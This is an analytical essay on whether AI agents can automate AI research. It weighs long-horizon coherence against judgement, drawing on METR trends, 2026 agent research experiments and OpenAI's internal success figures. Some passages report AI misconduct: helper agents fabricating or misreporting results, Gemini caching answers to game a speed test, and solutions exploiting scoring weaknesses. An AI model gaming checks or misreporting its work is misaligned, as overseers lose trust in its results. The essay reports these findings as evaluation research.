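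He proposed keeping the quality of each token the same and extending the time a model works. Letting a model use millions of tokens on a problem would be like giving a person months to work on it instead of a few minutes. He thought models mainly needed an "outer loop", meaning the ability to plan, check their work, correct errors and search among possible solutions. A little more training might be enough to teach them this.

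He also listed gaps other than this loop. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and knows nothing about the company's code, documents or people. He thought agents would also have to learn to use a computer as people do, and would probably need a somewhat better underlying model than GPT-4. Someone can accept all of this and still hold the middle conclusion only if these other gaps turn out to be smaller or easier to close than the missing loop.

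Pachocki's experience since then partly supports the premise. The Decoder reported that AI now does experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but that he still does not trust it to design complex systems. The two kinds of work differ in more than length. An architect can sketch the design of a complicated system in an afternoon, and that can require far more decisions than a week of coding from a clear specification.

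### The charge of circularity

Suppose a professor says a student failed to earn a doctorate because she lacks the ability to complete one. This is true but useless, because a doctorate takes knowledge, ideas, judgement and persistence, and the professor has not said which she lacks. The claim that AI agents lack the ability to do month-long research is open to the same objection.

Ngo's definition of "t-AGI" illustrates the problem. A system qualifies if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. His examples of what a one-month AGI must do include supervising large projects, becoming proficient in new fields and making novel scientific discoveries. A system that can do all that can do a great deal of AI research, but the definition already assumes that it has the necessary judgement and ideas. The claim that automated research needs only such a system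 is therefore not very informative.

METR's time horizon is less open to the charge because it is based on scores on specific tasks. It still combines several abilities, since METR credits its growth to reasoning and tool use as well as better handling of mistakes. The argument claims that improving coherence would now do more than improving any other factor to lengthen the horizon and raise research output, but METR's chart alone can't show this.

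Defenders can avoid the circularity by using "long-horizon autonomy" narrowly, to mean coherence. The diagnosis that AI systems lack this ability is then informative and could be false, but the claim that the ability is growing along a measured trend loses most of its support. If the term instead means the ability to finish long tasks, whatever they require, the trend is well measured but the diagnosis is almost uninformative. The argument looks strongest when a reader applies the narrow meaning to the diagnosis and the broad meaning to the trend.

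The broad sense still supports a reasonable forecast. AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks, and research projects are long tasks, so AI systems will probably complete research projects. Someone can believe this without a view on which ability AI systems lack. The forecast depends on whether length predicts difficulty as well for research as it does for the tasks in METR's suite.

A commenter on Ngo's post argued that what a person does during a month-long task matters more than the task's length. He had spent a month or two working out the basic design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. In that time he built up a set of concepts specific to the device, and afterwards he could immediately list the consequences of a weaker laser. He thought that AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which would also take a person a month, but that language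 models could not do a month of original lidar research without new algorithmic breakthroughs.

Ngo replied that a good summary of such a book is harder than it sounds, since an expert with a month to write one would also explore a rich network of ideas. He accepted that models would not master all month-long tasks at once, but he expected them to do so closer together than people would guess without his framework. This prediction can be tested. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on tasks of similar length and METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding both suggest that length misses much of what makes a task hard for models. However, models have improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks, which is some evidence for Ngo's view.

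Another way to avoid the circularity is to argue that coherence produces judgement. A person who thinks about a decision for a week usually decides better than one who answers at once. Aschenbrenner cites a 2021 experiment by Jones with the board game Hex, in which about 16 times as much computation during play made up for a tenfold cut in training computation. He suggests that if a similar trade-off held for language models, letting a model think 10,000 times as long might improve it about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

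Hex, however, has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can search through moves and score the outcomes. The lidar designer objected that if GPT-4 cannot answer an expert's question about string theory in five minutes, it probably could not in a thousand years. Who is right depends on whether the model can tell better answers from worse ones as it works. A model can check each attempt at a formal proof, but when choosing between two research directions, it may learn which was better only after running expensive experiments on both.

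Experiments could separate the abilities more directly. Researchers could improve a model's memory, change nothing else, and see how far its horizon lengthens. They could also pair agents with people who, in some runs, may only remind the agent of things it has already learned and, in others, may only suggest what to try next. If reminders helped more than suggestions on week-long research tasks, coherence would be the main gap. A count of human interventions like OpenAI's would be more useful if it separated these two kinds of help.

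### Whether the trend will continue to weeks

Clark relies on METR's chart for the claim that the ability is growing, and he cites Cotra's view that it is not unreasonable to expect tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. In 2023, before METR's chart existed, Ngo made what he called a very rough guess that task length would grow tenfold every year and a half. That means doubling about every five and a half months, which is between METR's earlier estimate of seven months and the more recent one of four. Because he started from one second and required systems to succeed on most kinds of cognitive task, he estimated that they would be coherent over several days in six or seven years, at about 2029 or 2030.

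He also gave reasons why long tasks might be especially hard to learn. The longer an agent works, the further its situation drifts from anything in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more time, so developers can gather less experience. An agent that spends four minutes on each attempt can make 360 attempts in a day, while one that spends four hours can make only six. Aschenbrenner also noted that the internet contains very few complete records of someone's thoughts over a month of work.

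Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed in the comments on Ngo's post. He expected developers to train systems mostly on shorter tasks, with a little training on longer ones. He guessed that human-level AI would take about 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, and thought that people who expected to need a lot of long-task training had something like 10^36 in mind, ten million times as much. The steady growth of horizons since then supports his view, at least for software tasks that a program can score.

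Kokotajlo also expected that systems able to do nearly every intellectual task of 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, would already be automating large parts of AI research. Models passed 33 minutes on METR's chart in 2024 (Clark puts o1 at about 40 minutes), but people were still doing nearly all of the research. This is consistent with his expectation, because he meant nearly all tasks of that length, while METR's horizon requires only 50% success on a limited set. For the same reason, a one-month horizon on METR's chart would not mean that a model could do nearly everything a researcher does in a month.

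### Learning the rest or replacing it with volume

Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed account of how AI systems would acquire the intuitions that coherence doesn't give them. He says automated researchers could read every machine learning paper, learn from every experiment their company had run and practise predicting the outcomes of millions of experiments. He thinks this could give them much better intuitions than any person has. The company would only have to train one and could then copy it.

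This seems plausible for the kind of intuition in the story about the intern. A company's records of past experiments and their results are good training data for predicting the results of similar experiments. They are less useful for experiments that nobody thought of running. They may also lead a model to make wrong predictions about very large training runs, because a company can afford only a few of those, so its records are mostly of small ones.

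A model could instead find interesting results by making many attempts. Clark describes a team of mathematicians who directed a Google Gemini model at about 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They obtained 13 solutions and tentatively judged one of them to be of somewhat broader interest. That would be a poor rate for a person, but it can be good enough for a model if each attempt takes little compute and people can quickly discard the failures. In AI research, however, an attempt often requires a training run, which uses chips that other experiments need.

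Aschenbrenner accepts that limited compute is the most important bottleneck, but he expects automated researchers to use the same chips at least ten times as effectively because they would make fewer mistakes and run only the most informative experiments. Choosing those experiments, however, requires the judgement that volume was supposed to replace. His reply therefore supports the idea that agents will learn judgement, but does little to show that they can do without it.

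He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that he calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. Bradbury asks why, if extra research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academic machine learning researchers don't contribute more to progress at the leading companies. One possible answer is that most academics lack the companies' chips and internal code. That is reasonable, but it implies that adding researchers without those things achieves little, and automated researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips.

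Breadth may be a better substitute than volume. A reader commenting on Clark's essay in his newsletter, Import AI, points out that few people master several branches of mathematics, so they miss some fairly easy results that require expertise in more than one. Models know a little of almost everything and could look for such combinations. The reader thinks something similar has happened in the theory of optimisers, where researchers borrowed ideas from statistical physics. One reader's example is thin evidence, but it describes a way to find new ideas using what models are already good at.

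Clark gives fully automated AI research a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 but only a 30% chance in 2027, because he thinks research requires some creativity and unorthodox insight that AI systems have not yet shown in a major way. He is struck that the standard example of machine creativity is still Move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo made in a 2016 Go match. If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

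### A forgetful researcher and a tireless one

Suppose a researcher with excellent judgement loses all memory of her current project every hour, but keeps her general knowledge and can write notes. She starts on the four weeks of building in the optimiser project. If each hour of work adds notes that take a minute to read, she spends half of every hour reading after 30 hours, and all of it after 60. She can shorten the notes, but then she may lose the one line about the faulty chip. However good her judgement is, she can't finish the software alone.

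This supports the weak conclusion, that agents need coherence to take over the engineering and that ability at single steps is not enough. It supports the middle conclusion less strongly. If a colleague shows her the savings of 8%, 5% and 1%, she can decide within ten minutes to ask for a larger test, because that decision requires little memory of the project. Many senior researchers work somewhat like this, reviewing several projects a week in short meetings while others keep track of the details. Good records, a team or a harness could supply much of the coherence she lacks. Whether people could split a whole research project into hour-long pieces is a separate, open question.

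But some of her judgement would never develop. The lidar designer could answer questions instantly only because he had spent weeks building up his ideas about one strange device. If he had lost his memory every hour, he would have started from general physics each time. So on projects unlike any before them, judgement comes partly from coherence, and this is the best support the thought experiment gives to the middle conclusion.

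Another worker might be tireless, forget nothing, never lose track of the task and follow every instruction, but choose poor experiments. He implements the new optimiser rule flawlessly, then spends a month refining it on the smallest model, where the savings look best, and never tests whether they hold on the largest. The weak conclusion holds again, because he is an extraordinary engineer if someone else chooses the experiments. The strong conclusion fails in his case unless he can learn to choose better or make up for poor choices by running many more experiments.

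Suppose the company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. An experienced researcher's ideas work one time in five and the tireless worker's one time in fifty, so she gets 20 successes a month and he gets 2. He would need 1,000 experiments a month to match her. Hiring nine more workers like him would not help, because they would share the same 100 experiments. If a test took only a few minutes on a single chip, he could run all 1,000 and make up for his poor choices.

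He could catch up with fewer resources by learning. If his success rate doubled each month, he would overtake the experienced researcher in the fourth month of improvement. His perfect memory should help, provided the results show him what he did wrong. But if he always compares new rules with badly tuned old ones, his records will fill up with false successes and he will learn the wrong lesson.

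The tireless worker also illustrates the circularity charge. The definition of long-horizon autonomy requires a good result, so he has that autonomy in engineering but not in research, even though he is perfectly coherent. The definition therefore can't support the claim that coherence is enough for the whole job.

Whether a company should prefer the tireless worker or the forgetful researcher depends on the people it already has. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, as Fortune reported. Senior researchers at such a company can choose good projects for the first few tireless workers, and each worker lets them test more of their ideas. The middle conclusion is most likely to be true in this situation. But if a senior researcher can choose good projects for twenty workers at most, the twenty-first adds little, and the company would do better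 to hire the forgetful researcher.

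## Experiments in which agents did research for days

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents long research tasks and kept detailed records of the work. These records can help show whether an agent lacks coherence or judgement. If it lacks coherence, it should forget results, abandon its plan or lose track of its instructions more often as the work goes on. An agent with poor judgement may make its worst decision within a few hours, and reminding it of what it already knows won't help much.

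### Six days on two unpublished questions

Most tests of AI research either use verifiable tasks or send AI-written papers to conference reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study behind the AI as Normal Technology essay on open-ended research. They gave an agent the main question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the people who had written that paper reviewed the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

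Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. One is about whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its typical pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's internal numbers. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. The goal is a detector that raises an alarm when TabPFN's accuracy falls on new data whose correct answers aren't yet known, but not when the data change in harmless ways.

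The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each paper it had $3,000 to spend on model use, a separate budget for renting GPUs, and access to the web. It had five days to finish, which the team later extended to six. It could start other agents to help and could check its remaining money and time. One helper acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agent also had instructions to use three outside AI reviewing tools.

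The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing during the TabPFN run, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical problem that required human help was a bug in OpenClaw. The agents' success surprised the team's collaborators, most of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

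Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The team found no sign that the agents hid or distorted experiments to make their papers look better. The agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. In the personas study, the agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful". It trained models on text typical of each trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. The reviewer David Africa called this measure "weak and potentially circular", because training on cheerful text would produce more cheerful words. In the TabPFN study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked,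 and concluded that no internal signal could work. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also found that the agent's alternative detector largely repeated published methods.

The papers had some merit. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one result was potentially significant: a model could learn the style of harmful answers without starting to give harmful ones.

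The rejections alone are weak evidence about which ability the agents lacked, and the details of how they failed are more informative. The METR-style curve that fits Claude Mythos Preview gives a 13% chance of success on a 160-hour task. An agent with that curve would fail two such tasks in a row about 76% of the time, and the original projects took months. Someone who thinks that agents only need longer horizons could have predicted the same result.

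### The first ten hours

Both agents began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them within ten hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in pilot runs, so they told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It stopped after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results, and never tried the others. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper reporting that the search had failed.

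Dropping a 42-hour plan after five hours was a failure of coherence, but the agent made a more damaging mistake when it treated one weak experiment as a refutation. It dropped the plan before it had much project history to forget, and following the plan would have helped only if the agent had used the extra time for better tests. The optimiser team would also be treating a weak experiment as a refutation if it gave up on its new rule after a single short run on the smallest model.

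The agents' response to criticism supports the same conclusion. The AI referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. It described the traits in the personas study as hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. They saw the relevant criticism repeatedly, so forgetting can't explain why they didn't change their approach.

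A better referee might have changed the outcome. The existing referee buried the fatal objections among minor ones and mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool was even more lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The stricter referee judged only bad papers, so it is unclear whether it could recognise good work.

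The agents managed their resources poorly too. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at judging how much an agent can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it may plan as if it worked at human speed.

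The agents' clearest failures of coherence were in following instructions. They acknowledged the rules on exploration early in the run but later ignored them. One never used the review that the team had bought for it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The team attributes this drift partly to the harness compressing earlier material. These failures fit the long-horizon argument, but an agent that remembered every rule could still have produced a paper with the same weak experiments.

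### Creativity, lock-in or the harness

The study's 24 co-authors disagree about what the agents lacked. The paper describes the main weakness as a lack of creative problem solving. The agents started with good ideas, but when those failed, they did not reframe the question or design a stronger test of the same idea. Some co-authors think the agents suffered instead from "epistemic lock-in", meaning they settled on an early conclusion and could not use evidence against it productively. Others see failures of reasoning and logic.

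A fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts might have found a better approach if lock-in was the problem, but would probably have run into the same difficulty if the model lacked creativity. The agents could have started helpers with an empty context at any time, but they rarely used them to start over. A controlled comparison could test the two explanations by forcing such restarts in some runs and forbidding them in others.

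Lock-in also complicates the long-horizon argument. A locked-in agent remembers its conclusion and stays consistent with it for days, so in one sense it is too coherent. Better memory could make this worse unless the agent also got better at noticing when it should stop trusting a conclusion.

A reader of the essay from AI as Normal Technology raised a different objection, that the study measured OpenClaw as much as Claude. Managing a budget, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend more on the harness than on the model. OpenClaw's bug strengthened this objection, because it crashed the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this affected the results, because the two papers were similarly poor. The run with more crashes did get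 the lower score, but two runs are too few to show whether the crashes mattered.

As a check, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, adding a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time left. Unlike Claude, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and had too little left for a proper large-scale test or for writing. The experiments were again too small, and the paper made no new contribution. The agent did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted naturally, whereas Claude had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

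The agents thus budgeted poorly in opposite ways in the two set-ups but ran weak experiments in both, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the weak experiments. A much better harness may still be possible, since the team spent less time tuning the Codex version. After the pilot runs, the team had also asked Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to improve the OpenClaw set-up. It made sweeping changes based on single incidents, and none of them seemed to address the main problems.

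The study was also limited to two papers. Its reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not simply report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result on TabPFN. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and interpretation, and recruited collaborators with other views. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

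### Ten weeks on one design problem

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an experiment that followed a single agent for about ten weeks. The two researchers, at University College Dublin, asked it to improve the design of a vision transformer, a type of neural network, that classifies images. Most vision transformers compare different regions of an image, but this one could compare only channels, the separate features it computes across the whole image. Standard methods would therefore often fail, which let the researchers see how the agent handled unfamiliar problems.

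The harness required the agent to read its research log, propose one change, start one training run and stop. When the run ended, the agent recorded the result. It kept the change if accuracy had improved and reversed it otherwise. The agent repeated this cycle about a hundred times and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time.

The first change, adding a standard component that the initial design lacked, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, from 69.67% to 91.08%. That was about 80% of the agent's total gain on this dataset. Accuracy reached 94.11% after 13 experiments, but only six of the next 29 improved it, by an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

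Nearly all of the earlier experiments had changed settings, such as the learning rate, and not the network's code. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and explicitly allowed it to change the code. They also required it to cite an earlier result for each proposal or admit that it was extrapolating. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 2 in 42 to 16 in 21, the success rate from 21% on the plateau to 38%, and accuracy from 95.10% to 96.59%.

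The evidence is too weak to support Safdar and Saadeldin's conclusion that the actions available to an agent mattered more than anything else for its long-run productivity. The researchers made three changes at once, so nobody can tell which one helped. Successful experiments after the changes gained an average of 0.19 points, hardly more than those on the plateau, though together they removed about 30% of the remaining errors. The study also has no human comparison, and a human researcher might also have slowed down at 94%, when little was left to gain.

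With help, the agent stayed fairly coherent over the ten weeks. It used its log to avoid repeating work and usually checked why a successful change had worked. Eventually the log became too long to use effectively, so the agent began writing a short summary of what it had learned. When the researchers briefly dropped the fixed format for log entries, the agent's decisions became noticeably worse. Good records seem to have done much to keep the project going.

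The agent's records did not always include the conditions under which a lesson held. On CIFAR-10, it found that blending pairs of training images hurt accuracy, and switching off this and a similar technique gained 0.68 points. It carried the setting over to CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, without questioning whether the finding still applied. Blending images turned out to add 0.77 points there. The agent tested such settings again only after a person told it to retune for the new scale.

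The last phase used ImageNet, a much larger set of images. Two of the 18 experiments improved the design, raising accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%. After the larger of the two gains, the agent tried five variations on the same component, and all failed. The agent wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another variation.

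Safdar and Saadeldin think the agent's caution came mostly from its routine of keeping only changes that brought an immediate improvement. This is a form of hill climbing, which can get stuck on a design that no single small change improves, even if a better design exists. The agent could not develop two designs in parallel, or combine two changes that failed separately but might have worked together. They attribute another habit to the model itself. After a bold idea failed, it made only safe proposals for several turns, even when the rules allowed another bold one. This division is their own judgement and was not tested by experiment.

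The project was also less autonomous than its length suggests. The researchers decided when to move to a new phase and spent one to two hours a day on supervision during active periods. Before the last phase, they gave the agent a list of five possible directions, and its experiments included versions of all five. They also told it to stop adjusting settings when it reached a second plateau. About 90% of the ten weeks was spent waiting for training runs to finish or for the shared computers to become available.

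### Taking away an agent's memory

These two studies describe particular projects, but they can't show how much coherence contributed to the results. A more direct test is to remove an agent's memory, keep the same model, and measure how much worse it does.

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AiScientist, a system from a project led by Renmin University of China. One agent directs several specialists that read papers, write code or run experiments. They communicate mainly through shared files that record plans, results, failures and unresolved questions, so a specialist that returns to a problem hours later can read what earlier ones tried. The researchers compared the full system with a version that lacked these files, giving each 24 hours and one GPU per task.

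On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published research from scratch, the system scored 33.7 out of 100 with shared files and 27.3 without them. The effect was much larger on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine learning competitions, where the full system won a medal in 82% of its attempts and the version without shared files won one in 50%. Nearly all of the second version's entries were still valid, and it won about as many bronze medals as the full system. The difference was mainly in silver and gold medals, which require many rounds of improvement after the first working solution.

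The comparison of AiScientist with and without its files is the best evidence here for the long-horizon argument. The underlying model was the same in both cases, and a better record of earlier work improved results most in the later stages, as the argument predicts. However, the tasks favor the argument because the goal is fixed and scores show whether a change helped. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the files, since a system built to work without them might do better than AiScientist does when they are removed. Even with the files, AiScientist earned only a third of the marks on PaperBench.

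In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed memory in a different way. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks lasting 2 to 12 hours. Every task started from a working but deliberately weak program or model, and an automatic check scored the improved version from 0 to 1. These tasks are much shorter than a research project, but the comparison is more controlled.

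About halfway through a run, the researchers gave a copy of the current solution to a fresh instance of the same model, with the conversation, notes and code comments erased. They then compared the next version it produced with the next version from the original instance. Memory helped six of the seven models on average, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model overall, gained 0.036, while LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker ones, gained 0.145.

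A strong model may need less memory because it can work out what to do next from the current solution, much as the forgetful researcher could judge the optimiser results in ten minutes. If so, memory could matter less as models improve. However, the solution preserves much of what an agent has learned, and the experiment measured only the next step. Forgetting could do far more harm over several days, when an agent must remember failed ideas that left no trace in the code. In a smaller number of cases, memory made the next version worse because the agent held on to a premature conclusion, which resembles the lock-in that some of the shadow evaluation's co-authors suspected.

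Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn from one task and apply the lessons to another, as the argument's fifth premise requires. Each model wrote a short file of lessons after a task and received it before attempting a different one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved most, by 0.093. Its lessons stressed checking work and undoing bad changes, and the number of attempts that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better on average. On one task it spent six rounds storing results for reuse, a trick it had learned earlier, even though the data hardly ever repeated.

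On a task that asked it to speed up a calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to store the answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test. Its score on that task rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster. On average, its results fell slightly. These findings modestly support the idea that agents can learn as they work. General habits of careful work seemed to transfer well, but specific tactics often did not. The experiment also did not require a model to learn which questions were worth asking.

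The same study partly answers the objection about harnesses. Three of the models attempted all the tasks in different harnesses, including their developers' own. Across harnesses, each model's best scores from three attempts differed by at most 0.035, while its average scores differed by up to 0.055. A good harness therefore made the models more consistent but barely raised their best results.

Special-purpose harnesses may help more. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a harness by studying an agent's behaviour on three tasks. After every five saved changes, the new version prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try something bigger. On one task, the agent then stopped polishing its Python code and rewrote it in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The same prompt might have helped the Dublin agent when its progress stalled. But the improved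 harness brought no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task, so we can't assume it would rescue an open-ended project.

### Competent work without new ideas

On the 36 tasks, all seven models reliably turned a proposed change into a program that ran correctly, scoring between 0.88 and 0.97 on the study's measure of execution. They scored lower, between 0.47 and 0.61, on a measure of how quickly the directions they chose led to a good solution. The second measure also depends on how hard a task is, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. Still, the pattern resembles the shadow evaluations, where the engineering was sound but the choice of experiments was poor.

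Li and colleagues then examined each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all. In 111 of them, the agent had mainly combined several established techniques. Sixteen exploited a weakness in the scoring. Only three contained a new approach, and even those used familiar components in an unexpected way. These three came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the two highest-scoring models.

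The exact number of new approaches is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions first. The researchers checked every solution it labelled new, but they would have missed any new approach it had put in another category. The tasks also reward any improvement in the score, so an agent has little reason to take risks when known techniques work. Still, the agents worked coherently for several hours and produced very little that was new, which counts against the idea that new ideas will appear simply because agents can work for longer.

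An earlier system shows that producing a complete research paper need not require much coherence over time. The AI Scientist-v2, made by Sakana AI, generates an idea, searches through many versions of an experiment and writes up the results. Most of these steps are short, and software carries the work from one stage to the next. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three of its papers entered blind review at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

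The reviews don't show that the pipeline did better research than the agents that worked for six days. Workshops usually accept less developed work than the main conference, and the reviewers had not spent months on the same question. Reviewers also often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Developers can also submit many cheaply generated papers and publicise only the successes, although in this case the number of submissions is known.

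The success of one paper out of three is therefore weak evidence about long-horizon autonomy. If Kirgis and colleagues had sent their agents' papers to a workshop, one of them might also have been accepted, since an AI reviewing tool had already recommended accepting early drafts. A paper can look finished after a day of well-organised short steps. The people who had worked on the questions for months rejected the agents' papers because of the data, the measures and the conclusions, which a reviewer with a few hours might have examined less closely.

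## What OpenAI and Anthropic measure in their own research

Outside experiments on AI research cover only a few projects. OpenAI and Anthropic can observe far more because their researchers hand work to agents all day. In September 2026, both companies published new figures on that work. The figures come from real research, but each company decides what to count, and outsiders can check very little.

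### How OpenAI judges success

OpenAI published its first report on 6 September and a second on 18 November. To find out how often agents succeeded, it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels the tasks researchers give to coding agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

OpenAI's September chart excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't establish, as well as any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The uncertain tasks could change the success rate substantially. Suppose the classifier finds 28 successes and 32 failures among 100 tasks and can't decide about the other 40. The published rate would be 28 out of 60, or 47%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

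Uncertain cases probably differ from the rest. A classifier can easily tell whether new code passes its tests, but it may be unable to tell whether an agent interpreted the optimiser's shrinking savings correctly, because only a full-scale training run could settle that. Leaving out such cases would remove much of the open-ended work that matters most to the argument about full automation. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the rates don't describe scientists alone.

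The September report gave success rates from January to July and counted tasks completed with human help as successes. These made up most of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours. The November report emphasised what agents finish on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

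Together, the two reports suggest that human help at least doubled the agents' success rate on longer tasks. If agents completed 13% of these tasks alone in March, and those were fewer than half of all successes, then agents and people together completed more than 26%. This is a rough estimate, because the reports cover different months and OpenAI revised its method in between, as Naam notes.

An intervention also doesn't always mean that the agent lacked an ability. A researcher may correct a bad plan, but may also just grant access to a group of chips or mention a decision from a meeting the agent could not attend. A more coherent agent would still need the second kind of help.

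### Task length and kind of work

The November report also breaks down success rates by type of work. In the table, the rates for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

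| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

Longer tasks fail more often, as the long-horizon argument predicts. In October, the success rate was 46% on the shorter group of tasks and 35% on the longer group, where tasks were twice as long. If the failure rate per hour were constant, as in Ord's formula, doubling the length would square the chance of success, lowering it further, from 46% to 21%. Success rates differ by 54 percentage points between monitoring runs and writing inference code, about five times the difference between the two length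 groups.

Part of that gap may come from task length, because a person can check on a training run in minutes while writing inference code may take days. The type of curve METR uses gives an idea of how much length could explain. A curve through the October rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups, reaches 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference only if the inference tasks are about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That is possible, since a typical check could take 15 minutes and a typical coding job ten hours. But launching a run would have to take almost 20 times as long as monitoring one, or nearly five hours in this example, which seems too long for a job that often consists of preparing settings and starting a program.

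Task length probably explains some of the differences between kinds of work, but not all of them. Success rates for each kind of work within each length group would settle the question. If agents still failed three in four one-hour tasks on inference code, they would need to improve at something other than working for longer.

The change since March gives the long-horizon argument more support. Based on the same type of curve, OpenAI's agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That length doubled roughly every five months, close to the pace in METR's chart. Success rates nearly tripled on the longer tasks and doubled on the shorter ones, so task length now lowers success by less than it did in March.

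The task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is weaker because it lies far outside both length groups, but Naam also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. For Google, which published a similar chart, he estimates about nine minutes. Errors have little time to build up in a quarter of an hour, so failures at this length suggest that agents can't do some short tasks at all.

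Naam estimates that extrapolating METR's chart gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes skilled outsiders. An expert in the field may be as much as ten times faster, so a task that counts as two hours on METR's chart could count as 12 minutes at OpenAI.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which affects all of these trends. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks. If a fifth of its work is monitoring, it succeeds 36% of the time overall. If researchers raise that share to two fifths, the rate rises to 47% even though the agent is no better. OpenAI warns that changes in the mix of tasks may have affected its figures.

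Between January and August, agents' work at OpenAI on technical help and monitoring grew notably, which should raise the overall success rate because these two kinds of work had the highest success rates in November. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which should lower it. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the data provide little evidence about how well agents would choose research directions.

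### Anthropic's automation index

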